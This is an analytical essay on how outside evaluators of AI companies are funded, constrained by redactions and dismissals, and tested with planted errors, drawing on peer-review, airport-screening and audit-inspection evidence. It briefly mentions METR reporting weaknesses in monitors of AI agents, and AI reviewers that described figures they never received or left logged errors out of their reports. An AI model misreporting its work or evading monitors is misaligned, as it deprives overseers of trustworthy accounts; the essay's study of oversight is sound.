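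Six METR staff have Anthropic laptops and desks, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic does not pay for this, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR accepts no donations from AI companies or their employees, and gets its money from individuals, charities and public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute. It apparently does not need Anthropic's money, since METR's *Updates* for August 2026 put its new funding commitments at about $71 million in six months.

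Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better and says that neither exists yet. Accenture also uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on a larger scale than any other customer. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in this kind of work, and that nobody has yet set standards for what such evaluators may see or how they should report.

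If all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, it would add about $200 million a year to revenue of around $70 billion, or 0.3%. Accenture could afford to lose that. But Duncan's position at Andersen suggests looking at the people doing the work. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the evaluations, and it is likely to depend on the contract much more than its parent does. Accenture also earns money by helping other organisations to use AI, so a finding that Claude was unsafe could upset its own customers. (Accenture was Andersen's consulting arm until the two split in 2000, which has no bearing on its independence now.)

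SecureBio reviews chemical and biological risks, so its terms matter most here. IT之家 describes who funds METR but not who funds SecureBio. SecureBio follows AEF-1, a standard for evaluators that covers conflicts of interest, so readers can check its next review of Anthropic for a statement of who paid.

Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it says companies pledged to "partner with independent external auditors or evaluators". The pledge gives critics something to hold a company to, but a company could keep it while choosing and paying its own evaluator. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of hiring software but seems to have been too narrow to change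 what employers did.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be a more independent client for a review because its members have no financial stake in the company. Its power to request a review would be more useful if the trustees also chose the reviewers and received the findings before Anthropic's managers suggested changes.

### Who can stop publication

Anthropic has given up the power to veto METR's publications. It can still require METR to remove certain categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, a Ukrainian report on the announcement.

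Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that a company that starts by reserving any right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Amodei had said that Anthropic could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. The law professor Lilian Edwards was still wary and expected redactions to be political and commercial. Chiodo's position can't be right for biology, because somebody must be able to remove details that could help an attacker. Edwards's worry is more serious, because a company can usually describe an embarrassing fact as commercially sensitive without lying.

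The arrangement had its first real test within three weeks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other AI developers. METR disclosed this at the top of its report and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

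This was much more than Anthropic had removed before. In its March review of the report on sabotage risk, METR (2026) found five redactions and agreed that none hid much that the public needed to understand the risk. METR also stated that the companies had removed nothing important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, beyond what the text noted. The November report covered a more commercially sensitive subject, which may explain the difference. But it was also the first big test of a policy of narrow redactions, and it left outsiders with a verdict they mostly couldn't check.

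METR could still publish findings that were awkward for Anthropic. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the private version of the report was less definite. It gave a central estimate just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also called a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", a criticism that a company with a veto might have removed.

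A biology review would probably lose even more of its evidence, since hazard would give the company a second reason to remove things. The right to say "Anthropic removed something that our conclusion depends on" would then be very valuable, because readers would know to treat the conclusion as only the reviewers' opinion. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and method as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, where more of the evidence is safe to publish than in biology.

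### Who can end the arrangement

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people, too many friends at the company, and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. He thinks an accountant with ties that close would often have to step aside.

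METR has criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report. It has also spent weeks attacking the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents, and reported new weaknesses in both. This record is some defence against the charge that METR is too friendly with the companies it reviews, but outsiders can't know what it decided not to write, and disclosing a friendship doesn't stop it from affecting someone's judgement.

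Gyges is right that Anthropic can end the access. Such testing is voluntary. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported on 9 September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute. Three days later, Amodei published his proposal for embedded evaluators. The comparison with banking makes the AI arrangement look better than it is, because a bank can't dismiss its examiners when it dislikes their questions.

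Publicity gives METR some protection. IT之家 reports that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion and had emphasized safety in its presentation to investors. Expelling the evaluators then would look terrible. That protection will weaken after the company goes public, and it does little against subtler pressure, such as slower answers or fewer invitations to meetings.

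### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on the company's employees, who face their own pressures. METR learned about the survey answer missing from Anthropic's February report by corresponding with staff, and could easily have overlooked the omission if staff had been afraid to reply.

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. They disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that he had been told the problem was how he communicated with it. In a letter, the three said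 they feared that OpenAI's internal statements about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The public evidence isn't enough to establish who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator might still send it something that company rules forbid. OpenAI also has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets, and it is reasonable for its rules to apply even when the recipient is a safety organisation. But if Korbak's account is accurate, the company punished someone for a conversation that outside review requires.

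Other employees don't know who is right either, and they have seen three colleagues lose their jobs in a dispute that involved an outside evaluator. Some will probably say less to evaluators. OpenAI had not stopped working with METR altogether, since METR published its test of the company's monitoring system on 22 October, though the testing may have taken place before the dismissals.

Anthropic says it encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues working on risk. This is a good rule, but employees still have to guess where the limits are. A company could remove much of the doubt by listing in advance what staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who keeps to the list. For a biology evaluation, the list should cover what the people who ran and graded the trial may say, because they are the most likely to know what went wrong.

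### What independence costs

A reviewer who has never worked with a company takes longer to understand it. Carcello and Nagy (2004) found that accounting fraud was more likely in an auditor's first three years with a client, and found no sign that it became more likely when the relationship was long. Companies planning a fraud may change auditors first, so inexperience isn't the only possible explanation, but the result is a reason to be cautious about replacing reviewers frequently.

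Chiodo says that auditors mainly need access to people, and that an auditor with a million documents can achieve no more than one with none. But he worries that embedded auditors who have a desk, a badge and drinks with the staff on Fridays will find it hard to criticise their new friends. Edwards calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The close contact with staff that helps embedded reviewers find errors may therefore make them less willing to report those errors.

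For example, if an insider found 80% of the errors and reported 60% of those, she would report 48% of the total. An outsider who reported 95% of what she found would have to find just over half of the errors to do as well. A competent outsider should manage that easily on a simple job, such as regrading samples. But she might find almost nothing if the job were to identify which groups of users a company had forgotten to protect, as Anthropic forgot its contractors.

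Gujarat's random assignment worked partly because any of the auditors could measure a chimney's emissions. If a central body drew AI reviewers at random from everyone with a biology degree, most of them would not know how to get the best performance from a model. A pool limited to specialists might contain a few dozen people, many of whom would already know the company's scientists. Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs someone to match every role in the development team, which would be hard for a team of six.

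A company can give up some control over its reviewers and still use the same specialists. It could pay a fixed fee for several years into an account it can't access, let an outside body choose the panel from a list of qualified people, and agree in the contract that any member may publish a dissent. The contract could also allow the reviewers to announce if the company ends the review early, and what they were examining at the time.

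## Plant known errors and measure how many the review finds

A panel that is free to speak can still miss most of the errors in the material it reviews. The most direct way to measure this is to add known errors, called planted errors, to the material and count how many the reviewers report. The share they report is the review's detection rate. Medical journals began testing their reviewers this way in the 1990s.

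### What journal reviewers found

*Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent all its reviewers a paper about a migraine drug trial that had never taken place. William Baxt and colleagues had written ten major errors into it, as they describe in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998). According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey that also covers peer review by people, the 203 people who replied found about a third of the major errors, and 68% did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. A careful reader can catch an unsupported conclusion from the text alone, so lack of access to other material doesn't explain why so many missed it.

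In *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) took a paper accepted by the BMJ, a general medical journal, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none, according to *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial by the BMJ's editor. Godlee et al. wanted to know whether reviewers would be more careful if they had to sign their reports or didn't know who had written the paper. Neither made a significant difference to how many errors they found. This is slight evidence that having members sign the verdict would not make a biology panel more accurate.

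The BMJ then tested whether training helped reviewers find more errors. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004), Schroter, Black and colleagues sent about 600 reviewers three papers over several months, each with nine major and five minor errors. After the first paper, one group attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-taught course, and the rest got no training. On the second paper, the trained groups found an average of 2.96 and 3.14 major errors, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. On the third, about six months after the training, the difference was no longer significant. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a 2016 analysis that pooled this trial with three others, found that training had no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports.

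| Test | Reviewers | Major errors planted | Average found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt and colleagues | 203 | 10 | about a third |
| Godlee et al. | 221 | 8 | 2 |
| Schroter and colleagues, first paper | about 600 | 9 | 2.6 |

The reviewers tended to find the same errors. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* that biased randomisation, a fault in how a trial assigns patients to groups, was the most frequently detected error in all three papers. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected the papers found it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject them. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. A second reviewer with the same training as the first may therefore find fewer new errors than the panel's size suggests.

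These scores probably understate what the reviewers could do. Years later, one reviewer from the BMJ test wrote to Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, told the journal there were others, and offered to look more closely. Three flaws were enough for an editor to reject the paper, so he had done his job, but he would have scored only three out of eight. A test should ask reviewers for every error they can find.

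Reviewers in the training trial also spent only about two hours on a paper and had no access to the underlying data. A cleared panel with three weeks and the raw records ought to find much more than 30% of the errors. But nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much more, and the journals had also assumed their experts would catch serious mistakes.

### What AI reviewers find and miss

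Researchers have recently run many more of these tests on AI models, which are cheap to test and don't get tired. According to *The role of large language models in the peer-review process*, OpenAI's GPT-4 found 7 of 13 planted errors in an early study. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI systems. The best, GPT-5.5, found 71 and the worst, a commercial reviewing tool, found 30. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) used papers from eight other fields, and their best system found 71.6% of the errors. Models released since then would probably do better.

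AI reviewers found about twice as many planted errors when their instructions said what to check. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning. They gave Anthropic's Claude Code the same model and tools each time and changed only the prompt. It found 29% of the astrophysics errors when asked in one sentence to write a referee report, and 61% when given detailed instructions on what to check and how. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two older models, which found 12% of 145 errors, and 22% when also told to cross-check the numbers and figures. Anyone commissioning a panel could give it similar instructions at no cost.

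Claude Code could also have downloaded the papers that the astrophysicists cited, but it never did. A system that had to open them found 47% of the citation errors, while Claude Code found 27%. A human panel allowed to see raw records may also never look at them, so its report should state which ones it opened. In Alharbi's study, half of the reviews by models given only the text described figures the models had never received, so a detailed report is not reliable evidence that the panel looked at the records.

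DeAngelo's distinction between discovering an error and reporting it also applies to automated reviewers. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test with one error planted in each of 115 papers. The best system reported 27% of the errors. It had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of its review. This is a good reason to collect a panel's working notes as well as its final text.

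Combining different systems found more errors, but running the same model three times did not. Together, Litvak's systems found 93 of the 100 errors. The seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper, such as a statement that the authors had disclosed all their measures and exclusions. Reviewers are bad at noticing omissions. Anthropic's February report had the same kind of fault, because it left out the contractor platforms.

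These scores don't show that AI models are better reviewers than the BMJ's doctors, because the papers and errors were different. Models and people also look for different things. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison, people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about the paper as a whole, such as comments on its novelty. A biology panel could have models search thousands of records for wrong grades and mismatched figures while its human members work on the threat model.

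### Testing airport screeners

Airport screening also reassures people who can't judge how well it works. US screeners take more than 2,000 guns a year from passengers' bags, but calculating a detection rate also requires knowing how many guns they miss. Inspectors from the Department of Homeland Security therefore went through checkpoints undercover with mock weapons and explosives.

In June 2015 ABC News reported that airport screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests. That is a detection rate of about 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 12%, so bad luck can't explain it. GBH's *Head of TSA reassigned after tests reveal security failures* (2015) reports that the Department of Homeland Security reassigned the acting head of the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) and ordered retraining. The secretary would not confirm ABC's figure because the results were classified.

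The TSA's managers already knew that its screening was weak. According to Defense Daily's *TSA's Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*, the inspector general, John Roth, told a congressional subcommittee that the agency's internal tests had produced similar results. Passengers had continued to trust the screening, and the leak did more than the testing to change what the public believed.

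The department's inspector general has published short summaries of later tests. DHS OIG (2017) reported weaknesses in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures, and made eight recommendations, but gave no detection rate. The secrecy is reasonable, since an attacker could use the rate to estimate his chance of getting a bomb onto a plane. But it also has a drawback, and CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes how a classified report on more recent tests stalled inside the department.

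A biology panel's detection rate is much safer to publish than the evaluation itself. Reporting that a panel found four of ten planted errors in a trial's records would help nobody make a weapon or get past a model's safeguards. A company that refused to publish the rate would need to give a reason other than security.

### A test for a secret biology review

The people who plant the errors should work for neither the company nor the panel. If the company planted them, it could choose easy ones to make a friendly panel look good, or give the panel the list. A biosecurity specialist, a statistician and someone who has run laboratory trials would be enough. All three need the same clearance as the panel. They should be chosen by whoever commissions the review, which could be Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or a government institute. One records manager at the company would have to help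 put the errors into the files and promise not to tell colleagues.

Planting ten errors, two of each of the five kinds, would give a first impression. They should be serious enough to matter and harmless to read, and none should change any biological instructions. The evidence that exposes each error must stay in the files, because it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for missing something nobody could have found. The examples below are invented.

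| Kind of error | What the team changes | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong threat model | The analysis assumes that attackers always work alone, although the company's policy also covers small groups | Compare the assumptions with the policy |
| Missing part of the system | The list of people who can use the model omits one group of vetted customers | Check the list against account records |
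| Weak test design | The report claims the model had ten attempts at each question, but it had one | Look at the test logs |
| Data or grading | The results table counts two failed samples as successes | Regrade the samples |
| Conclusion too strong | "No significant difference" becomes "no uplift" | Read the confidence interval |

The team should have other specialists check the planted errors before using them. When Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 of their own, they judged 33 to be real errors, 2 not to be errors, and 5 unclear. If a biology test had the same problem, a reviewer could lose marks for not reporting something that wasn't an error.

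Some parts of the file should contain no planted errors, so that the team can count false alarms. Otherwise a panel could get a high score by objecting to everything. Zubeldia and colleagues gave their AI reviewers clean copies of each paper. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the complaints were clearly false. But among the leading models, 30% of the complaints about mathematics were false on the astrophysics papers and 67% on the machine-learning papers.

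The reviewers should know in advance that the file may contain planted errors, but not how many or where. This warning probably won't distort the result much. One of the groups in Godlee et al.'s experiment didn't know it was taking part in a study, and the groups didn't differ significantly in how many errors they found.

Questions to the company are a bigger problem. If a reviewer asks the scientist who ran the trial about an altered figure, she will say it isn't hers. Reviewers should therefore send all questions in writing to the records manager, who can answer those about planted errors from the altered file. This slows the review and rules out the informal conversations that helped METR find the missing survey answer. A good compromise would be to start with written questions and allow free conversation once the test is over.

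Before the review begins, the team seals its list of planted errors and publishes a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if anybody edits the list. Otherwise, a company embarrassed by a real mistake could pretend it was planted.

After the panel submits its provisional findings, the team opens the list, tells the reviewers what it planted, and gives them the original records. Two people compare these records with a copy made before the test to confirm that every change is gone. The reviewers recheck any conclusion that depended on an altered record and then write their verdict. Nobody deciding whether to release the model should see the altered file or the provisional findings, because a planted "no uplift" might influence the decision. Airport X-ray machines similarly add a picture of a fake weapon to the image of a real bag and reveal the test to the screener immediately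 afterwards.

The public report could state how many errors of each kind the team planted, how many of those the panel found, how many false alarms it raised, how many hours it worked, and how many real errors it also found. The report need not describe the errors, and keeping the planted ones private lets the team use similar ones again.

Companies that don't want altered files near a live decision could plant the errors in a retired model's records instead. This is safer, and the files don't have to be restored afterward. But the reviewers would probably guess that the old case was the test and work harder on it, so the score would reflect their ability more than their performance in the real review.

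### How much a small test can tell

Suppose the panel finds three of the ten errors. Its observed detection rate is 30%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 7% to 65%. A panel with a true rate of 7% would find three or more errors about one time in forty, and a panel with a true rate of 65% would find three or fewer about as often. Even if the panel found all ten, the interval would extend down to 69%.

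Planting more errors narrows the range of plausible detection rates. If a panel finds 9 of 30 errors, the range is 15% to 49%, and if it finds 30 of 100, the range is 21% to 40%. A hundred planted errors would overwhelm a real review, so it makes more sense to plant ten in each of several reviews by the same panel and combine the results. Ten errors are still enough to identify a panel that finds almost nothing, which may be the most useful thing to know.

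The interval assumes that finding one error doesn't make a reviewer more or less likely to find the next. This was roughly true of Zubeldia and colleagues' AI reviewers within any one paper. It might be less true of a panel that runs out of time halfway through the files and misses every error in the rest.

A single percentage can also hide which kinds of error the panel missed. A panel that found three out of ten errors could have caught both grading errors and one exaggerated conclusion but neither of the errors in the threat model. For a reader worried about the threat model, the relevant score is zero out of two, though two errors are too few to support any firm conclusion. The results should appear separately for each kind of error, even when the numbers are tiny.

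### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planted errors measure how well the panel finds errors, but a reader also wants to know how many real errors remain. If two reviewers work separately, the overlap between their findings gives a rough answer. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then checking how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Say one reviewer finds six real errors and another finds five, with two in common. The second reviewer found two of the first one's six, or a third. If she finds a third of all errors, her five imply a total of about 15. This simple estimate tends to be wrong when the numbers are small, so statisticians use a version by Douglas Chapman:

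N = (a + 1) × (b + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here a and b are the numbers of errors each reviewer found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. In this case N = 7 × 6 / 3 − 1 = 13. The reviewers found nine different errors between them, so about four remain.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 3.7, so the true total could easily be anything from the nine errors already found to about 20. The estimate also depends heavily on how many errors both reviewers found. If they had only one in common, the formula would give a total of 20, with ten still unfound. If they had three in common, it would give between nine and ten, with one or two unfound.

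The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same errors. The method assumes that the second reviewer is no more likely to find an error the first one found than any other error. But some errors are easier to find than others, as biased randomisation was for the BMJ's reviewers, and people who trained in the same laboratories tend to overlook the same things. If an evaluation leaves out a group of users and neither reviewer thinks to ask who else can use the model, the estimate won't include that omission, because the formula can't count errors that neither reviewer could have found.

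The bias can be severe. If two reviewers each found 60 of 100 errors and their findings were independent, they would have about 36 in common, and Chapman's formula would give a total close to 100. If their findings instead had a correlation of 0.5, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means they find exactly the same errors, they would have 48 in common and would have found 72 between them. The formula would then give a total of 75, suggesting that three errors remained when there were really 28. A correlation that high is realistic, since Zubeldia and colleagues compared six AI reviewers or groups of them and found correlations from 0.2 to 0.54.

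Reviewers' findings can also overlap too little. If a statistician checks the numbers while a virologist checks the laboratory work, they may find no errors in common because they divided the job, and the formula will greatly exaggerate the total number of errors. False alarms also inflate the estimate, since two people rarely raise the same one. The method therefore requires both reviewers to cover the same material without talking to each other, and somebody else to confirm that the errors they report are real.

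Unlike planting errors, the overlap method doesn't require anyone to tamper with the files. A panel could use both methods. If the team planted ten errors and the overlap formula, applied to those alone, gives a total of seven, its estimate for the real errors is probably also too low.

### What a clean verdict is worth

Outsiders can use a review's detection rate to work out how much a clean verdict should reassure them. Suppose 40 of 100 confidential analyses contain a material error, a figure used only for illustration because nobody knows the real one. A review that catches 30% of the flawed analyses stops 12 and passes the other 28 along with the 60 sound ones, so 28 of its 88 clean verdicts (32%) are wrong. If the review catches 90%, it passes only 4 flawed analyses, and 4 of its 64 clean verdicts (6%) are wrong.

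In general, if p is the chance of a material error before the review and d is the chance that the review reports one when it is there:

P(error | clean verdict) = p × (1 − d) / [p × (1 − d) + (1 − p)]

| Detection rate | Chance that an error remains after a clean verdict | Chance of a clean verdict | Chance of five in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 32% | 88% | 53% |
| 60% | 21% | 76% | 25% |
| 90% | 6% | 64% | 11% |

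A clean verdict from the weaker review lowers the chance of an error only from 40% to 32%, which gives the public little reassurance. If we know only that the panel found three of ten planted errors, its detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. After a clean verdict, the chance of an error would be 38% at the lowest rate, almost unchanged, and 19% at the highest, about half what it was.

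A long record of clean verdicts looks impressive but may be a sign that the review is missing errors. Five clean verdicts in a row are about five times as likely from the review that catches 30% of errors as from the one that catches 90%. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of review equally likely should be 83% confident of having the weaker one after five clean verdicts.

This result depends on several assumptions. Each of the five separate analyses must have the same 40% chance of an error, independent of the others, and neither review can ever raise a false alarm. The companies must also send both reviews work of the same quality. This assumption is the most likely to fail, because a company that expects a strict review may correct its mistakes first. If only 5% of the analyses that reach the strict panel are flawed, it will give five clean verdicts in a row 79% of the time, compared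 with 53% for the weak panel, so the same record becomes evidence that the panel is the strict one. A planted-error test can distinguish these cases, because the company has no chance to correct the planted errors before the panel sees them.

False alarms would make clean verdicts less informative. Under Edelman's condition, if a panel objected to sound analyses as often as to flawed ones, a clean verdict would leave the chance of an error at 40%.

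The detection rate in the formula is the chance of catching a flawed analysis, while a planted-error test measures the chance of catching each error. The two are the same only if a flawed analysis contains exactly one error. If it contains three that are equally hard to spot, a panel that finds 30% of errors will find at least one of them 66% of the time. When that panel finds no errors, the chance that the analysis is flawed would be 19% instead of 32%. But when it finds one and the company fixes it, two more may well remain, so readers shouldn't treat the corrected version as if it had passed.

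### Unrealistic errors and resentful reviewers

The best objection to planting errors is that they may be unlike real ones. Litvak admits that nobody knows how common each type of error is in real papers, and had to discard the first set because it was too easy for the models. The TSA complained that its tests were unrealistically hard. John Pistole, a former head of the agency, told lawmakers that testers know the screeners' procedures and can hide things in ways that "not even the best terrorists would be able to do", ABC News reported. A review panel could fairly make the same complaint about an error designed by somebody who knew exactly what the panel would check.

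Real mistakes are the best models for planted ones. AI-biology reports contain several, including an uplift trial score reported without its range, a test format that had hit its ceiling, and a risk assessment that left out 50,000 people. The team could put disguised versions of these into the file, though this would cover only mistakes that somebody eventually noticed. The team should also vary the difficulty, as Zubeldia and colleagues did with subtle, clear and blatant versions of each type, because if a panel misses blatant errors, it hardly matters how realistic they were.

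A planted-error score is more useful for comparing panels, or the same panel before and after a change, than for estimating how many real errors a panel finds. Errors are hardest to plant in threat models. Experts disagree about how much hands-on skill an attacker needs, so a good reviewer may find an assumption sensible even though the team planted it as an error. The team can plant contradictions between the threat model and the company's documents, but it can't easily plant a subtle misjudgement about attackers, which may be the most dangerous kind of mistake.

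Reviewers may also resent the test, because they are busy and eminent, and a deliberate trick wastes their time and might embarrass them. Some will refuse to take part. Schroter and colleagues considered 1,256 reviewers, of whom 609 agreed to take part. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found fewer errors in it than those who stayed (2.11 compared with 2.67). If weaker reviewers also tend to avoid tests, the published scores will come from better-than-average panels.

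Asking reviewers for general consent in advance, paying them for the extra days and scoring the panel as a whole would remove most of their objections to planted errors. Gujarat's pollution auditors accepted much stricter terms, including pay that depended on their accuracy. Experts who refuse a test with ten planted errors are asking for a great deal of public trust when they vouch for a secret analysis that could affect millions of people.

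## Examine what past reviews found and what was done about it

Few review bodies have published a planted-error score, so readers usually have to judge them by the errors they found in real work. Such a record is harder to interpret than it looks. If inspectors find fault with 20% of the work they examine, the figure depends on how much of the work is bad and also on how much of the bad work they notice and report. Ignoring false alarms:

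share faulted = share that is bad × chance that inspectors fault bad work

If inspectors find problems in 20% of the work, it could be that 25% is bad and they catch 80% of it, or that 80% is bad and they catch 25%. Financial auditing has long public records, and one study of fraud uses a method that separates how common fraud is from how often it is caught.

### What audit inspectors find

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the US Congress created after Enron, inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, examine the riskiest parts of the auditors' files, and publish how many audits were seriously deficient. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, report these figures for the six largest US firms:

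| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |
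| All six | 99 of 287 (34%) | 81 of 312 (26%) | 39 of 312 (13%) |

Smaller firms tend to do worse. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives a deficiency rate of 39% across all firms inspected in 2024. The PCAOB counts audits of brokerage firms separately, and their rate in 2025 was 66%, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

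In a deficient audit, the auditor approved the accounts without enough evidence, but the accounts may still be right. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026) explains that its inspectors often can't tell whether they are, because they have only the auditor's files and the company's public statements, with no direct access to the company's managers or books. Likewise, a faulty review of a biology evaluation means that the reviewers had too little evidence for their verdict, not that the model is dangerous.

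The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a commentary from the audit profession's organisation, points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected in 2025 led a company to correct its accounts. This is weak evidence that the other 311 sets of accounts were right, although the Center offers it as reassurance. Inspectors who read part of an audit file and can't examine the company's books will seldom discover that the accounts are wrong.

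The deficiency rate also depends on how inspectors choose their cases. In 2024 the PCAOB picked 48 of EY's audits because they looked risky, and 17 of those were deficient (35%). It picked another 16 at random or for a special project, and one of those was deficient (6%). A regulator could therefore halve the deficiency rate it reports by picking fewer risky audits, even if the auditors did the same work. A panel that reviews only the biology evaluations that companies volunteer might have a low rate for the same reason.

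Britain's regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), grades audits rather than passing or failing them. Its *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (2026) covers 116 audits. The FRC judged 79% of them to be good or to need only limited improvements, the same share as the year before, but the number needing significant improvements fell from ten to three, a change the 79% figure doesn't show. The share judged good or needing only limited improvements was 83% at the six largest firms and 46% at the rest, where the FRC inspected only 13 audits and six met that standard.

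### Better audits or softer inspectors

The combined US rate for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) fell from 20% in 2024 to 8% in 2025. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), George Kramer, who was a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that audits improved this much in a year. He calculates that if nothing had changed, a drop this large would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. He estimates that the earlier trend would have brought the rate down to between 14% and 17%.

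Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the drop, but either better audits or softer inspections could have produced it. Suppose a quarter of the audits in 2024 were bad and inspectors faulted 80% of those, which gives the 20%. The 8% in 2025 could mean that only a tenth of the audits were bad and inspectors still faulted 80% of them, or that a quarter were still bad and inspectors faulted only 32% of them.

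Kramer suspects that inspections became more lenient. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members, reduced its budget and made it cut staff. The Big Four's reports for 2024 all had the same date and came out in March. The next year's reports had dates up to two months apart and came out in August, which would make sense if some firms had persuaded the board to drop findings from the drafts. The PCAOB had published a staff study of the previous year's improvement, but it published none of this much larger one. The law keeps any challenges to draft findings confidential, and Kramer admits that he is piling one speculation on another.

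EY gave Ho and Flook another explanation, saying its result came directly from a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. All six firms' rates had also fallen the year before, when the PCAOB still had its old board. However, Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the share of audits with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025 in a worldwide survey by audit regulators. Firms in the same international networks carry out many of these audits, which makes a sudden improvement in the United States alone a little suspicious. Yet each national firm is a separate business, and the American ones may simply have spent more.

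Some improvement seems likely, but outsiders can't tell how much. Kramer suggests that companies hiring these auditors ask them which findings were in the draft report but not in the final one. The same question would be useful after a secret biology review, because the company may have asked the panel to drop some findings.

### Who uncovers fraud

Another way to judge auditors is to look at who exposed known frauds. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They drew most of the cases from shareholder lawsuits and tried to exclude frivolous ones. Of the frauds that companies' own managers did not disclose, employees exposed 17%, the media 13%, industry regulators 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission 7%.

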